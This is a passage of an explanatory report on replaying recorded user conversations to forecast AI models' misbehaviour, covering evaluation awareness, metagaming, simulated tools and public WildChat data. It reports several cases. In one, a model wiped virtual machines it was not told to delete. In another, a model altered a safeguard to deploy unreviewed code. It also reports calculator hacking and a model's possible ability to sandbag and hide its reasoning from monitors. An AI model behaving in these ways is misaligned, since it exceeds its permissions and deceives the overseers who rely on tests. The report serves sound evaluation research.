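But this was an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in these releases, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test. The only other check on the audit's sensitivity is indirect. The team audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and calculated that it would have caught any new kind that appeared in more than about 3 of 100,000 answers. This calculation assumes that the audit never overlooks a kind that occurs at least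 ten times, which is doubtful for subtle faults.

Replay later underpredicted calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. It seems better at revealing a fault than at measuring it. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its replay of GPT-5.6, which is somewhat reassuring because the simulation had improved by then.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines the test result if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of the test prompts, testers will see a violation rate of 0.05%, a hundredth of the true rate. Using more of these prompts would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. If the model suspects only 5% of replayed conversations, testers will see a rate of 4.75%.

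Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from every group of standard benchmarks. The benchmarks were recognizable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

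A model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of tests. GPT-5.2 mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its makers intend) in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests. All the replay rates were within 2.6 times the rates in real use.

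Metagaming is broader than awareness of being tested. It includes any reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model, even if the model doesn't think it is in a test. OpenAI tracked both through one stage of training for its o3 model. Explicit awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage was meant to improve ability and included no alignment tasks. A test that worked on one version could therefore become misleading for the next without anyone intending it.

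The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes nothing is at stake may be careless. *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a report on OpenAI's research by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, says that models with more metagaming heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

### Agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder for agents, which edit files, run programs and send messages. An unreleased agent that reran a recorded task on live systems could delete data or leak a password, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to prevent. The recorded results of the old agent's actions can't replace live systems, because the new agent may take actions that have no recorded result.

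OpenAI's solution is to simulate the tools with a second language model. If the agent tries to read a file, the simulator returns what the file would probably contain. Williams and colleagues gave the simulator the original recording, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to online services.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model received a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers had refined the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and a different judge might still detect differences that this one missed.

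Some evidence supports the forecasts. Replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it wiped three others instead.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Sol and its successor, Astra. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In one of the flagged runs, Astra altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code.

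But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original recordings. Other models produced the recordings, so part of this gap may come from Astra itself rather than from flaws in the simulation. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's comparison, in which the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. The judge was Sol, though, and Astra may notice clues that Sol misses. Replay still seems to have made Astra less suspicious than purpose-built tests did. In its own tests, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one.

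When OpenAI left out every task on which Astra or Sol had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Leaving out these tasks helps only if the model states its suspicions. Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol, and its reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that it would probably fail to catch Astra secretly underperforming on purpose.

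### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers without access to the company's private recordings can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough warning but not for ranking similar models.

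Sheahan and Carroll also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking using WildChat conversations, about as often as it occurred in real use, so an outsider with early access to the model could probably have found it. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty grew about threefold, presumably because an answer alone rarely shows that the model had doubts.

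The public data worked much worse for faults connected with agents, such as false claims to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as for other faults. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, so they rarely recreate the long, tool-heavy work in which such faults occur.

Auditors can also use WildChat to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. The agreement is strong, but both methods may largely be measuring ordinary quality rather than dangerous behaviour, and GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. WildChat forecasts have also been checked only against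 ChatGPT's real rates, so an auditor who uses them on another company's model can't tell how large the error is.

### Which test escapes replay could catch

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 of 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs in 1 of 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Engineers could replay a larger share of the risky conversations and correct the estimate afterwards, as in importance sampling, but they would have to know which ones were risky.

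Short tests usually miss problems that arise in long conversations, and replay only partly fixes this. Each recording includes everything that came before the new answer, so replay covers histories that testers would never think to write. But the candidate model writes only the last reply, so its own mistakes cannot build up. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, possibly because they tracked behaviours that a grader can see in a single answer rather than slow declines.

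Recordings are least useful when a release changes what people do with the product. If an update gives a chatbot access to users' bank accounts for the first time, old conversations won't show how people use it. By definition, a few of the tracked faults can also be identified only when the model's reasoning is readable. For instance, the grader counts a false statement as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false.

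Applied to the earlier cases, replay would probably have caught some faults and missed others:

| Fault | Could replay have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Flattery in the GPT-4o update | Very likely, if someone compared the manner of old and new answers |
| More frequent goblins | Yes, if someone counted words |
| Length limits in Claude Code's system prompt | Probably, if software could score the recorded tasks |
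| Claude Code's lost reasoning after an idle hour | Only by running the whole program and recreating the pause |
| Anthropic's misrouted requests | Only by sending the replay through the servers that customers use |
| Chips that miscalculate | Not by testing a sample of chips |
| Kumma's explicit conversations | Not before the first sale, when there were no recordings |
| Waymo cars that passed school buses | Possibly, with a good simulation of traffic |

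The first two faults show that replay reveals a fault only if someone checks for it. If "goblin" rose from 20 to 55 answers per million, a replay of 700,000 would contain about 39 mentions instead of 14, which is a clear difference. But none of OpenAI's 20 categories covers goblins, and its audit searched for misalignment, not harmless quirks.

Replay finds shared defects much more easily than defects in individual units, because engineers usually run it on a few machines of their own. ByteDance did find faulty GPUs this way, but by rerunning a workload on the suspect chips themselves.

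Replaying recorded drives might have caught the school-bus fault. At 2,000 encounters a week, four weeks of recordings would have included about 8,000 stopped school buses. Judging by the citations alone, the faulty software would have driven past about six of them. But traffic is harder to replay than a chat. Once the simulated car moves differently from the one in the recording, the simulation has to predict how the bus, the children and the other drivers would react, and a wrong prediction could hide the fault or show one that doesn't exist.
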